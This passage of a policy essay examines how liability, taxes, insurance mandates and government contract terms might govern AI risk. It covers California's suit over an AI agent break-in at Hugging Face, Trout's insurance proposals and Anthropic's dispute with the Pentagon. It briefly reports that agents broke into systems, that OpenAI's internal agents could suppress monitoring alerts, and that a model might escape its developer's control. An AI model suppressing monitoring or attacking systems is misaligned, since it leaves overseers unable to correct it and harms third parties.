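The break-in at Hugging Face shows the limits of ordinary damages. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, which would probably be a modest sum for OpenAI. California is worried about a future incident. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that AI agents could hack into the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Damages for past losses don't account for that risk.

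Bonta therefore accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an old legal claim that governments use against conduct that endangers the community. A state can bring it without waiting for each victim to prove an injury, and can ask the judge to order the danger removed. In his second main claim, unfair competition, he alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. The court has not ruled on any of the claims.

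If Bonta wins, the judge would have to decide what OpenAI must do. An order to keep experimental agents under control would be much harder to write than the nine conditions set by Italy's privacy regulator, which mostly called for notices and forms. A court also has no engineers to check whether the company is complying. The parties might agree on outside monitors, but the lawsuit would then be a slow way to get the kind of auditing that Illinois has already written into law.

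The suit may also discourage companies from being open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that found more capable models harder to supervise. The eight states that sued in October also quote the company's statements about Hugging Face. Labs could conclude from this that they should publish less. But Bonta also attacks OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so silence carries some legal risk too. The net effect depends on which risk a company's lawyers consider larger, and I suspect many would rather defend a short public record than a long one.

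### Washington's preference for existing law

In autumn 2026 the federal government moved toward liability as its main answer to AI risk. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has rejected new safeguards and said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force warned companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that did not comply.

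An unspecified penalty can deter more than a small published one, as the Haifa day-care study suggests, but only if companies believe it could be serious. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government to use against AI companies whose agents cause harm. If the companies' lawyers agree, the threat of prosecution will do little to deter them until a prosecutor wins a case.

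The administration's approach also leaves open who should pay. An agent's behavior depends on both the developer, who trained the model, and the deployer, who gave it instructions and access to other systems. Courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between them, and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the question is unsettled.

The division of liability between developer and deployer matters because each controls different precautions. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent causes $1 million in expected harm a year. The developer could cut that harm by $400,000 by spending $100,000 on training, and the retailer could cut it by $300,000 by spending $50,000 to restrict the agent's permissions. If only the retailer is liable, it will restrict permissions, but the developer will improve the training only if customers can recognize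 a safer model and will pay more for it. If each pays half the damages, both will act, because the training reduces the developer's liability by $200,000 and the restrictions reduce the retailer's by $150,000, which is more than each measure costs.

An equal split doesn't always work, however. If the training cost $250,000, it would still be worth doing, but the developer would skip it because it would save the developer only $200,000. A negligence rule handles this better in principle. A court could hold the developer liable for the whole loss whenever it skipped training that reasonable care required, and judge the retailer's permissions in the same way. But courts would then need to know what training is reasonable, and the industry changes its methods every few months.

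*Car Accidents in the Age of Robots* (2021), by Alessandro De Chiara and colleagues, models a simpler case in which a manufacturer can invest in safety and people choose between driving themselves and buying a driverless car, which shifts liability to the manufacturer. In the model, strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers did better than negligence because it gave manufacturers more reason to invest and drivers more reason to switch. But owners of driverless cars no longer pay for accidents, so they have too little reason to limit how much they travel. The paper suggests that owners should also pay a sum to a third party after an accident. A business that deploys thousands of AI agents and bears none of the losses would have the same incentive to use too many of them.

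### When developers underestimate the risk

Even a developer that pays for all the harm it causes may release a product it shouldn't. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) trace this to disagreement about risk. They assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their systems will do to other people, and that a regulator can't observe how optimistic they are.

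Suppose a developer expects a profit of $30 million from a release, and the product might cause $1 billion of harm. Society's best estimate of the chance is 10%, so the expected harm is $100 million and the release is a bad idea. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay $10 million in damages and make a net profit of $20 million, and it goes ahead. A court could correct for this by multiplying damages by ten, but only if it knew how far the developer's estimate fell short. This problem would remain even if every developer could pay for any loss.

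The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can sell the system to everyone, to nobody, or to a limited group as a beta test. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, and a large enough one is certain to, but larger tests also expose more people to potential harm. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system fully.

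A tax at release equal to the harm the regulator expects corrects the second decision, whether to release. The developer in the example would face a $100 million tax and hold the product back. Kaplow and Shavell recommended this kind of schedule. But it can distort the first decision, whether to test, and cause too much testing. This is apparently because an optimistic developer expects the test to reassure the regulator and lower the tax, and so overestimates the test's value. The people in the test bear the risk of that mistake.

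Their solution uses neither prices nor liability. The regulator either approves the system or requires a test of a specified size, then uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or order the system withdrawn. In the model, this two-stage procedure produces the best possible outcome. The 2023 version of their study had found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient by itself, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. That combination still worked fairly well for developers who could not pay for all the harm.

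The procedure resembles the supervised trials that financial regulators and road-safety agencies already run for new products and driverless cars, but it depends on two assumptions that fit AI less well. The regulator must have a better estimate of the risk than the developer, which isn't obvious when the developer employs most of the people who understand the system. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a first-period release can be reversed, which is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers but not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

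### Harm too large for anyone to pay

A catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth, and after a large enough one there might be no working court to sue in. In response, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have turned out much worse. The damages would be high enough to cover the part of the risk that is uninsurable because no one could pay for it afterwards.

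Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, for an expected cost of $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so it counts the expected cost as only $10 million. The same flaw also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a lesser accident that costs $50 million. If a court adds $10 billion in punitive damages for the lesser accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $1 billion and so takes the full risk into account. Under this rule, the Hugging Face break-in could have been very expensive.

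This would be a large change to US law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 200 times the ordinary damages. It also depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put that chance at 1 in a million, the same reasoning would give $100 million instead of $10 billion. Weil's method also produces no payment if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

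His proposal is still the most direct attempt to make liability cover the risks that worry safety researchers most. It would also give developers a strong reason to find and fix small failures before they reached a court. Whether insurers would cover such awards is a separate question.

### Taxing AI before the harm

Taxes avoid several of these difficulties because the government collects them whether or not anyone proves an injury. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to compensate people who bear its costs, and to pay for regulators. Damages discourage harmful activity and compensate people who win their cases, but they don't pay for regulators.

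Taxes work best where many companies each contribute a little to a harm that is easy to measure. Faivre and Cen use electricity as an example. A utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centers. No household could prove which data center had raised its bill, so a lawsuit would fail on causation. But utilities already meter electricity, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

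Taxing the electricity that data centers use would encourage more efficient training, while taxing the capacity they reserve would encourage them to forecast their needs accurately. Overestimates can raise other customers' bills, because the utility may pass on the cost of capacity that it planned for but the data center did not use.

A tax could also compensate authors for AI training on their books where damages can't. Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books is fair use, so under that ruling authors have no claim over it, even if the resulting models reduce demand for their work. Congress could tax AI companies and give part of the money to writers without settling whether training should be legal. It could do so with a simple majority, since tax bills can avoid the Senate filibuster. The government also already has the auditors and collection powers that new AI regulators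 lack.

A tax on computing also has practical weaknesses. Companies can move computing to places with lower taxes or pass the cost on to customers. It is difficult to separate AI from other computing. The tax could fall on the developer, the deployer or the data center's owner, and courts face the same problem when they divide liability. Faivre and Cen think that harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poor candidates for taxation, because a company shouldn't be able to buy permission to discriminate.

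A tax on computing would also do little about the conduct in the three disputes. Anthropic would have paid the same tax whether it bought its books or pirated them, and a chatbot that protects teenagers uses about as much electricity as one that doesn't. Damages fall on careless companies rather than careful ones, but only after someone has been harmed. For a tax to have the same effect in advance, its rate would have to depend on how safe each system is, and to set that rate the government would need the kind of testing that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

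## Insurance for AI risk: exclusions and proposed mandates

A court can make a company pay only after an injury, and only as much as the company owns. Insurance could help with both problems, because the company pays a premium every year, before any accident, and victims can draw on the insurer's capital as well as the company's. But in 2026 insurers were excluding AI from ordinary business policies, and Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Some researchers want governments to require the leading developers to buy insurance. This requirement would put a price on risk if insurers were willing to sell the cover, and would stop the developers if they were not.

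### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer loses money when its customers cause accidents, so it has a reason to watch them, and it can set terms that they must accept to get cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how insurers have done this in other industries. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that audits and insures AI agents. It would gain if more developers had to buy cover, although it did not fund his paper. Insurers' main tools are:

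- Pricing by risk: the insurer of US nuclear plants adjusts each plant's premium according to what its inspectors find.
- Deductibles: the customer pays the first part of every loss, so it still has a reason to avoid accidents.
- Audits and monitoring: car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive.
- Conditions of cover: cyber insurers often refuse to insure a company that lets staff log in with only a password.
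- Refusal: an insurer can decline a customer, or decline to pay a claim if the customer broke the terms.

Suppose a retailer wants $10 million of cover for an AI agent that handles refunds. The insurer quotes $300,000 a year, or $200,000 if a person approves every refund above $500 and an auditor can check the logs. If the approvals cost $60,000 a year, the retailer will adopt them, even though no law requires it to.

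Insurers sometimes improve safety for everyone. Car insurers, for example, paid for crash tests and campaigned for mandatory airbags. Trout also cites some direct evidence that monitoring works, from a US study in which the drivers who accepted monitoring were safer to begin with and became 30% safer once their insurer monitored them.

An insurer has less power than a regulator in two ways. It cannot stop a company from operating without cover, though large business customers often require their suppliers to have general liability and cyber policies, so a company that is refused cover can lose contracts. It also has a financial stake only in harm that its policyholder would have to pay for. If courts decide that a chatbot company owed no duty to the victim of a shooting, the insurer has no reason to charge more for that risk. Insurers also will not cover harm that a policyholder causes on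 purpose.

### Insurers write AI out of their policies

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Brokers expected insurers to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims, under the policies' general wording. Courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. Some insurers experienced this in the 2010s, when they found that they owed money for cyberattacks under policies whose prices did not account for them.

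Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, responded with optional exclusions for general liability policies, available from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover bad professional work. He warned brokers that most of their clients had not checked whether they were covered.

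An exclusion returns the risk to the company that uses the AI. If the company is rich enough to pay for any accident it might cause, this could improve safety, because it no longer has an insurer to absorb the loss. But a small company may have too few assets for the threat of liability to make it careful, and its victims may get nothing. There appears to be no public count of how many policies now contain an exclusion, and no study of whether companies used AI less, or more carefully, after losing cover.

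Some of the demand has moved to specialist insurers. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A typical claim might involve a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% after the policy began.

AIUC combines insurance with certification. It has written a safety and security standard for AI agents, has auditors test agents against it, and uses the results to set insurance prices. This could give customers a safety rating from a company that loses money when the rating is wrong. But AIUC also earns more when more agents pass, and a new insurer may accept weak results to win business. A few years of claims data would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

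The new policies mostly suit ordinary mistakes. The gap in coverage for catastrophes is much older than AI. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any single mistake. If the limit is $5 million per claim, a company whose error leads to 50 lawsuits receives $5 million in total.

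### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. The company warned that a single insurer, or even the entire insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also disclosed that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

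Companies list every serious risk they can think of in such filings, partly because shareholders can sue over risks they omit. The warning is therefore weak evidence that any insurer has turned Anthropic down. Liberty's cyber chief still called the warning "a signal", according to *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026).

The filing contains firmer evidence about ordinary losses. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the full cost of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, that the cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits is rising, and that it has given indemnities (promises to pay another party's losses) with no upper limit. Business customers that cannot insure their use of AI have more reason to ask developers for such promises.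 Exclusions may thus move some of the risk from deployers to developers, who know more about their models but may also have trouble insuring them.

### When insurance makes a company safer

Shavell showed that an insurance mandate improves safety if the insurer can observe the customer's precautions and worsens it if the insurer cannot. Trout builds on this by first asking why companies in an industry would take too little care without insurance, since insurers can only improve safety where it falls short. He then asks whether insurers would do enough to outweigh moral hazard.

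For frontier AI, he finds several reasons for too little care that an insurer could help correct:

- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results, so each developer does too little of it. An insurer that covers all the developers benefits whichever of them uses the results.
- Developers are racing for customers. An insurer doesn't care who wins, so it can insist on minimum precautions from everyone.
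- One terrible accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but the developer that causes it bears only part of that damage.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, especially about disasters that have not happened yet. Insurers study rare disasters for a living, and EU rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

Anthropic told investors in its filing that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, which supports the point about the race.

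Trout puts less weight on the standard argument for mandates, that the company cannot pay. He considered whether developers could pay for a $20 billion loss, which he thinks is the most that commercial insurers would cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each could. He thought smaller developers would probably go bankrupt, except possibly Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money. His figures for Anthropic are out of date. He put its annual revenue at about $2 billion, but EconoTimes reports $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, along with a net loss of $80.7 billion.

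Suppose an accident would cost $2 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.1% a year, for an expected cost of $2 million, while an insurer puts it at 1%, or $20 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million would halve the risk. An uninsured developer thinks the safeguard would save only $1 million, so it skips it. If the developer has to buy full cover and the insurer takes $10 million off the $20 million premium for using the safeguard, the developer adopts it. If the insurer cannot check whether the safeguard is in place, the premium stays at $20 million and the developer skips the safeguard.

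Several conditions make it more likely that insurers will do the checking:

- The customers are few and large. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more of their attention.
- The possible losses are catastrophic. With small, frequent losses, an insurer can sell cheap policies and wait for the claims to show what is dangerous. It can't afford to learn that way from a $2 billion accident.
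- The law is clear and strict. If a company escapes liability whenever it appears to have been careful, an insurer may spend its money on lawyers and paperwork instead of on safety.
- The insurer is a specialist or a mutual, meaning an insurer that its policyholders own.
- One insurer has most of the market. In a competitive market, a rival can offer a lower premium to a customer that another insurer has paid to make safer.

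Trout's evidence for the second condition is that pollution insurance sometimes seems to have made companies less careful about frequent small leaks but more careful about catastrophic ones, such as those from underground storage tanks.

The last condition can also have the opposite effect. Courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers every developer may therefore prefer that none of them improves much, because one developer's better practice could make the others look negligent. Trout's answer is strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm whether or not they had followed industry practice. But that would be as large a legal change as the mandate itself.

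### A broad mandate or a narrow one

Trout proposes an insurance mandate that would apply to only a few companies, and thinks that requiring every company that builds or uses AI to carry some insurance would achieve very little.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | many developers and deployers | a few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | a wide variety, including small accidents | specific catastrophes |
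| Amount of cover | about $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | allowed | not allowed for harms such as infrastructure failure or biological weapons |
| Insuring through the company's own subsidiary | allowed | not allowed |
| Insurer's financial strength | no minimum | a high rating from an independent agency |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for a new market, sell thousands of small policies and wait for claims. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company and have no reason to challenge it about safety. The mandate would then fall mainly on smaller companies.

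The narrow mandate would change much more, because almost nobody has such cover today. But an ordinary insurer probably would not sell it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6–10% of the limit each year, whereas companies usually pay 0.05–0.5% for cyber insurance. Cover of $500 million would then cost $30–50 million a year, compared with at most $2.5 million at cyber insurance rates. He expects insurers to stop selling cover much above $500 million.

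Insurers typically aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims, so an insurer that charges 8% of the limit is pricing the policy as if there were about a 4% chance each year of paying out the full amount. Part of the 8% probably compensates the insurer for not knowing the true chance of a payout.

To fill the gap, he suggests that governments encourage the developers to set up a mutual, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers to assess risks. If the developers failed to agree, governments would threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool and sell the cover at a higher price. Either arrangement would probably leave one specialist insurer with the whole market, which he favors.

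Trout only partly addresses the problems of a mutual with so few owners. Ordinary insurance works because thousands of customers rarely have accidents at the same time. Five developers that use similar methods might all discover the same dangerous flaw in the same month. Rivals would also have to let the mutual's inspectors see their most secret work. And since the policyholders own the insurer, they might set terms that are easy for them to meet but too hard for a new competitor. Trout's high minimum rating would make it harder for the mutual to underprice the risk, but would do little to protect newcomers.

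### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. In the industry's early days, no insurer would cover a plant. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers would sell, which was $60 million, and promised another $500 million from the government. It also capped the industry's total liability at the sum, $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. An operator now buys about $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors share the excess, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and shared payments total around $16 billion.

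The first $500 million of coverage works much as Trout wants AI insurance to work. A single specialist, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it. The insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those that do worse. Operators also own a mutual that insures their property.

All reactors split the cost of the shared layer equally. A $10 billion accident would leave $9.5 billion for this layer, or about $100 million per reactor, and the operator responsible would pay the same amount per reactor as the safest operator in the country. This gives operators a reason to monitor one another but only a weak financial reason to fix their own plants. The stronger reason is that a serious accident destroys the operator's own reactor, which is worth billions. An AI developer lacks this incentive, because it would keep its data centers even if its model helped someone attack a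 power grid.

The record also can't show how much insurance contributed to safety, because a federal regulator licenses every US nuclear plant and can shut it down. No agency yet has such powers over AI developers. The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $70 million, so the shared layer has never had to pay. In Japan, compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed ¥10 trillion (over $60 billion), about four times what the US arrangement could raise.

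The clearest lesson from the Act is that insurers began selling cover they had refused to sell once the government agreed to back them. Over time, the industry took over most of the burden. The same approach might work for AI, but once harm exceeds the liability limit, an operator saves no money by preventing more of it.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance looks more like AI insurance, because it covers software that changes quickly and attackers who adapt. Its record supports two different conclusions.

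Trout uses cyber insurance to show that insurers can price a new and dangerous risk. He looks at the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, which they usually want to be between 40% and 60%. In 2017, the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion, but the cyber insurance loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. From 2015 to 2017, among insurers writing the most complex policies, only about the worst-hit 5% paid out more than they collected, and they usually recovered within two years. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion without causing a large rise in premiums.

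Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums sharply. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which insurers had not foreseen, and notes that loss ratios later returned to normal. He concludes that insurers handle known risks well, even when the odds are uncertain, but do badly with risks nobody has thought of.

The low cyber insurance loss ratio in 2017 shows that selling the insurance was profitable, but not that customers became safer. Much of NotPetya's cost fell on property insurers, including a claim of about $1.4 billion from the drug company Merck, so it was not counted in that ratio. Insurers also limited their cyber losses by excluding many catastrophes, as Trout acknowledges.

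*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, addresses customer safety. In Trout's account of their work, cyber insurers have struggled to tell well-protected companies from badly protected ones, and have based prices mainly on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and sector. After a breach, some insurers hired lawyers who helped the customer keep damaging findings secret, which reduced the customer's liability but left others less able to learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect company-specific pricing to be at least as hard for AI.

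Trout replies that insurers can still set conditions, and that crude prices help by discouraging companies from doing too much of something risky. For example, if an insurer charges $50 a year for each AI agent, a company will switch off agents that earn less than that. But it has no reason to make the rest safer, since a safe agent costs as much to insure as an unsafe one.

So far the record of cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurance makes customers more careful, and Trout, who argues that insurers can stay in business selling it. An AI insurance mandate would need insurers both to make customers more careful and to stay in business. Trout's best argument that they could is that a specialist insurer with five customers and $2 billion at stake on each would examine them much more closely than a cyber insurer examines its thousands of small customers.

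### Other proposals

In September 2026 Trout returned to the idea of a mutual with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, two of AIUC's founders. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026), they argue that someone needs to be responsible for managing AI risk and that courts cannot do it. Courts are slow, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have the developers' own money at risk. It would enforce standards, pool safety research and have members review one another's incidents.

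Incident review may be the most valuable part of the proposal for a mutual. Other chatbot companies learned nothing from the Character.AI settlement, for example, about which safeguards had failed. A mutual could investigate an accident and share the findings with every member, although the public might never see them. The proposal is not independent support for Trout's paper, since he helped write both.

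In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS worries that businesses will hesitate to use AI if they can't insure it. He proposes four federal interventions to build an insurance market that speeds up adoption.

The two aims are compatible if insurers charge careful companies less, but they conflict if the government makes cover cheap for everyone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, affordable terrorism insurance largely disappeared, and Congress agreed to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Companies bought more cover, as Congress intended. But the government charges insurers a flat rate, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that US insurers became less careful than those in countries with comparable schemes. A federal program for AI insurance could likewise bring cover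 back but weaken insurers' incentive to check which companies deserve it.

A government could also set the requirement much higher, at $10 billion to $100 billion per developer, as an alternative to a pause. Developers could continue as long as they found someone willing to bear a loss of that size. The appeal is that the decision would rest with people who would lose money if they were wrong, instead of with the developers or with officials who know less about the technology. A pause stops careful and careless developers alike, whereas under this rule a developer could go ahead if it convinced insurers that its model was safe.

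Even $100 billion would cover only part of the worst risks. Beyond that sum, the insurer would be as unable to pay damages as the developer. Nobody can sell insurance against human extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely. This is plausible where both would start with the same failure, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

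### When an insurance requirement becomes a ban

An insurance mandate is a graduated measure as long as a company can buy cover for less than the activity earns. If no insurer will sell it, the mandate has the same effect as a ban. Trout's estimates suggest the point at which this would happen for a leading developer.

| Cover required | Likely response of insurers | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
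| about $100 million | several compete to sell it | a price |
| a few hundred million dollars | a few sell it, at 6–10% of the limit a year | a high price |
| $2 billion | none sell it without intervention | a ban, unless a mutual or pool exists |
| over $20 billion | more than any company can buy today | a ban, unless a government provides cover |

Most of the $10 billion to $100 billion range therefore amounts to a pause for now. Property and casualty insurers in the United States hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital in total. A single $100 billion policy would put 9% of that at risk, and policies of that size for five developers would put 45% at risk. No regulator would let insurers concentrate their capital like that.

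The price can also exclude small companies long before the cover runs out. Paying $50 million a year is a minor expense for a company with Anthropic's revenue, but it would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $100 million. This is one reason to limit a mandate to the largest developers or to scale the cover to how widely a company deploys its models.

Legislators may create a ban this way without knowing it, whereas campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence say so openly. Nobody decides when such a ban ends. Insurers could start selling coverage because the models had become safer, or just because they had spare capital that year. They could also withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI, as many did when the US market for liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s, and a developer that had met every safety condition might then have to stop.

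If insurers won't sell the cover a mandate requires, a legislature can allow alternatives, but each has drawbacks. Letting companies use captives or show that they have enough assets keeps them operating, but then no outsider checks their precautions. Trout would forbid captives for this reason, even though doing so makes a shutdown more likely. Government cover solves the supply problem but tends to come at a flat price. Forcing insurers to form a pool keeps some of their incentive to check precautions, although insurers that have to sell may check less carefully.

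If an insurance requirement took effect before rival developers had set up a mutual insurer, they would have to stop until they agreed on premiums, inspections and each member's share of the losses, which could take years. The stoppage would press them to reach a deal, but it would also let a developer able to wait hold up its competitors. Congress avoided this problem with nuclear power by requiring operators to buy cover and promising $500 million in government indemnity in the same law.

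## Government purchasing conditions for AI suppliers

A government that buys AI can set terms for its suppliers without passing a law. Like any customer, it can write what it wants into the contract and buy from someone else if the supplier refuses. This works only on companies that want the contract, so it does not affect the operator of a nudify site, who will never bid for one.

Even a supplier that wants a government contract compares its value with the cost of meeting the conditions, much as a company facing a national ban compares the value of the market with the cost of complying. But a supplier may also be able to limit a change to one customer. Suppose a federal contract would earn a developer $20 million a year, and the government asks for a change that would drive away other customers worth $50 million a year. The developer will refuse unless it can build a separate government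 version for, say, $5 million. If it does, the government gets the change it asked for, but the product stays the same for everyone else.

### What US agencies ask of chatbot suppliers

The Department of Energy (2026) traces the current rules to April 2025, when the White House replaced the previous administration's policies on buying AI. In July President Trump signed his order against "woke AI", and in December his budget director told agencies how to apply it. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains the order's two conditions for language models. The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily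 see them. Read literally, the second condition would let a supplier keep a political slant if it disclosed the slant.

Agencies must ask every supplier of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model card or similar document that summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles

Leading developers already publish most of this. An agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of political bias tests, or a list of changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. But Vought told agencies to avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where practicable. He set no pass mark for neutrality, so agencies depend largely on officials to notice and report biased answers.

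A supplier that breaks the conditions gets a chance to fix the problem. If it refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default. Vought also told agencies to label the requirements as material to payment, so a supplier that lies about meeting them may be liable under the False Claims Act. The act lets the government recover three times its loss, which could be up to $30 million on a $10 million contract.

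The conditions apply to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones. They exempt national security systems and models that agencies obtain under a free open-source license, and they expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends them. No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract over a biased model.

It is hard to tell whether the July 2025 order made chatbots more neutral. In October 2025, OpenAI published tests of political bias in the models it sells to everyone, and Anthropic did the same in November. The timing suggests the order had some influence, but both companies also have customers across the political spectrum. A developer has little reason to build a separate neutral version for the government when most other customers want neutrality too.

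The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, tried to go much further. In March 2026 it published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's system for any lawful purpose, barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies, and prohibited foreign AI. A supplier could have been in breach if its chatbot declined to write malware for an official.

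The June version of the GSA's proposed clause dropped the license and the bar on refusals, and softened the prohibition on foreign AI. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the GSA would have to give a supplier written notice and time to correct a violation before terminating the contract. The June version also capped what a supplier would owe for removing its system. The GSA apparently made these changes in response to law firms' criticism of the March terms. The Pentagon did not back down from a similar demand it was making at the time.

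### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's refusal

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. Anthropic had been a willing military supplier before the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

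Anthropic built special models for national security work, called Claude Gov, and gave defense users looser terms than its other customers. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

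In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could do with data about Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a condition of every Pentagon AI contract.

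On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the other that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced penalties on social media, and the formal designations followed within a week.

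| Measure | What it prohibited | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency, after a phase-out of up to six months | the California court held it unlawful |
| Hegseth's order | any business between military contractors and Anthropic | the California court held it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2010 defense law | Anthropic's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | the California court held it unlawful |
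| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, including through contractors | the appeals court in Washington upheld it, and Anthropic wants a rehearing |

### The sums at stake

The Pentagon agreement itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth $200 million over two years, and each year's $100 million equaled about one day of revenue at the rate the company reported for the first half of 2026. Losing that money was unlikely to change the company's mind about something it considered central to its purpose.

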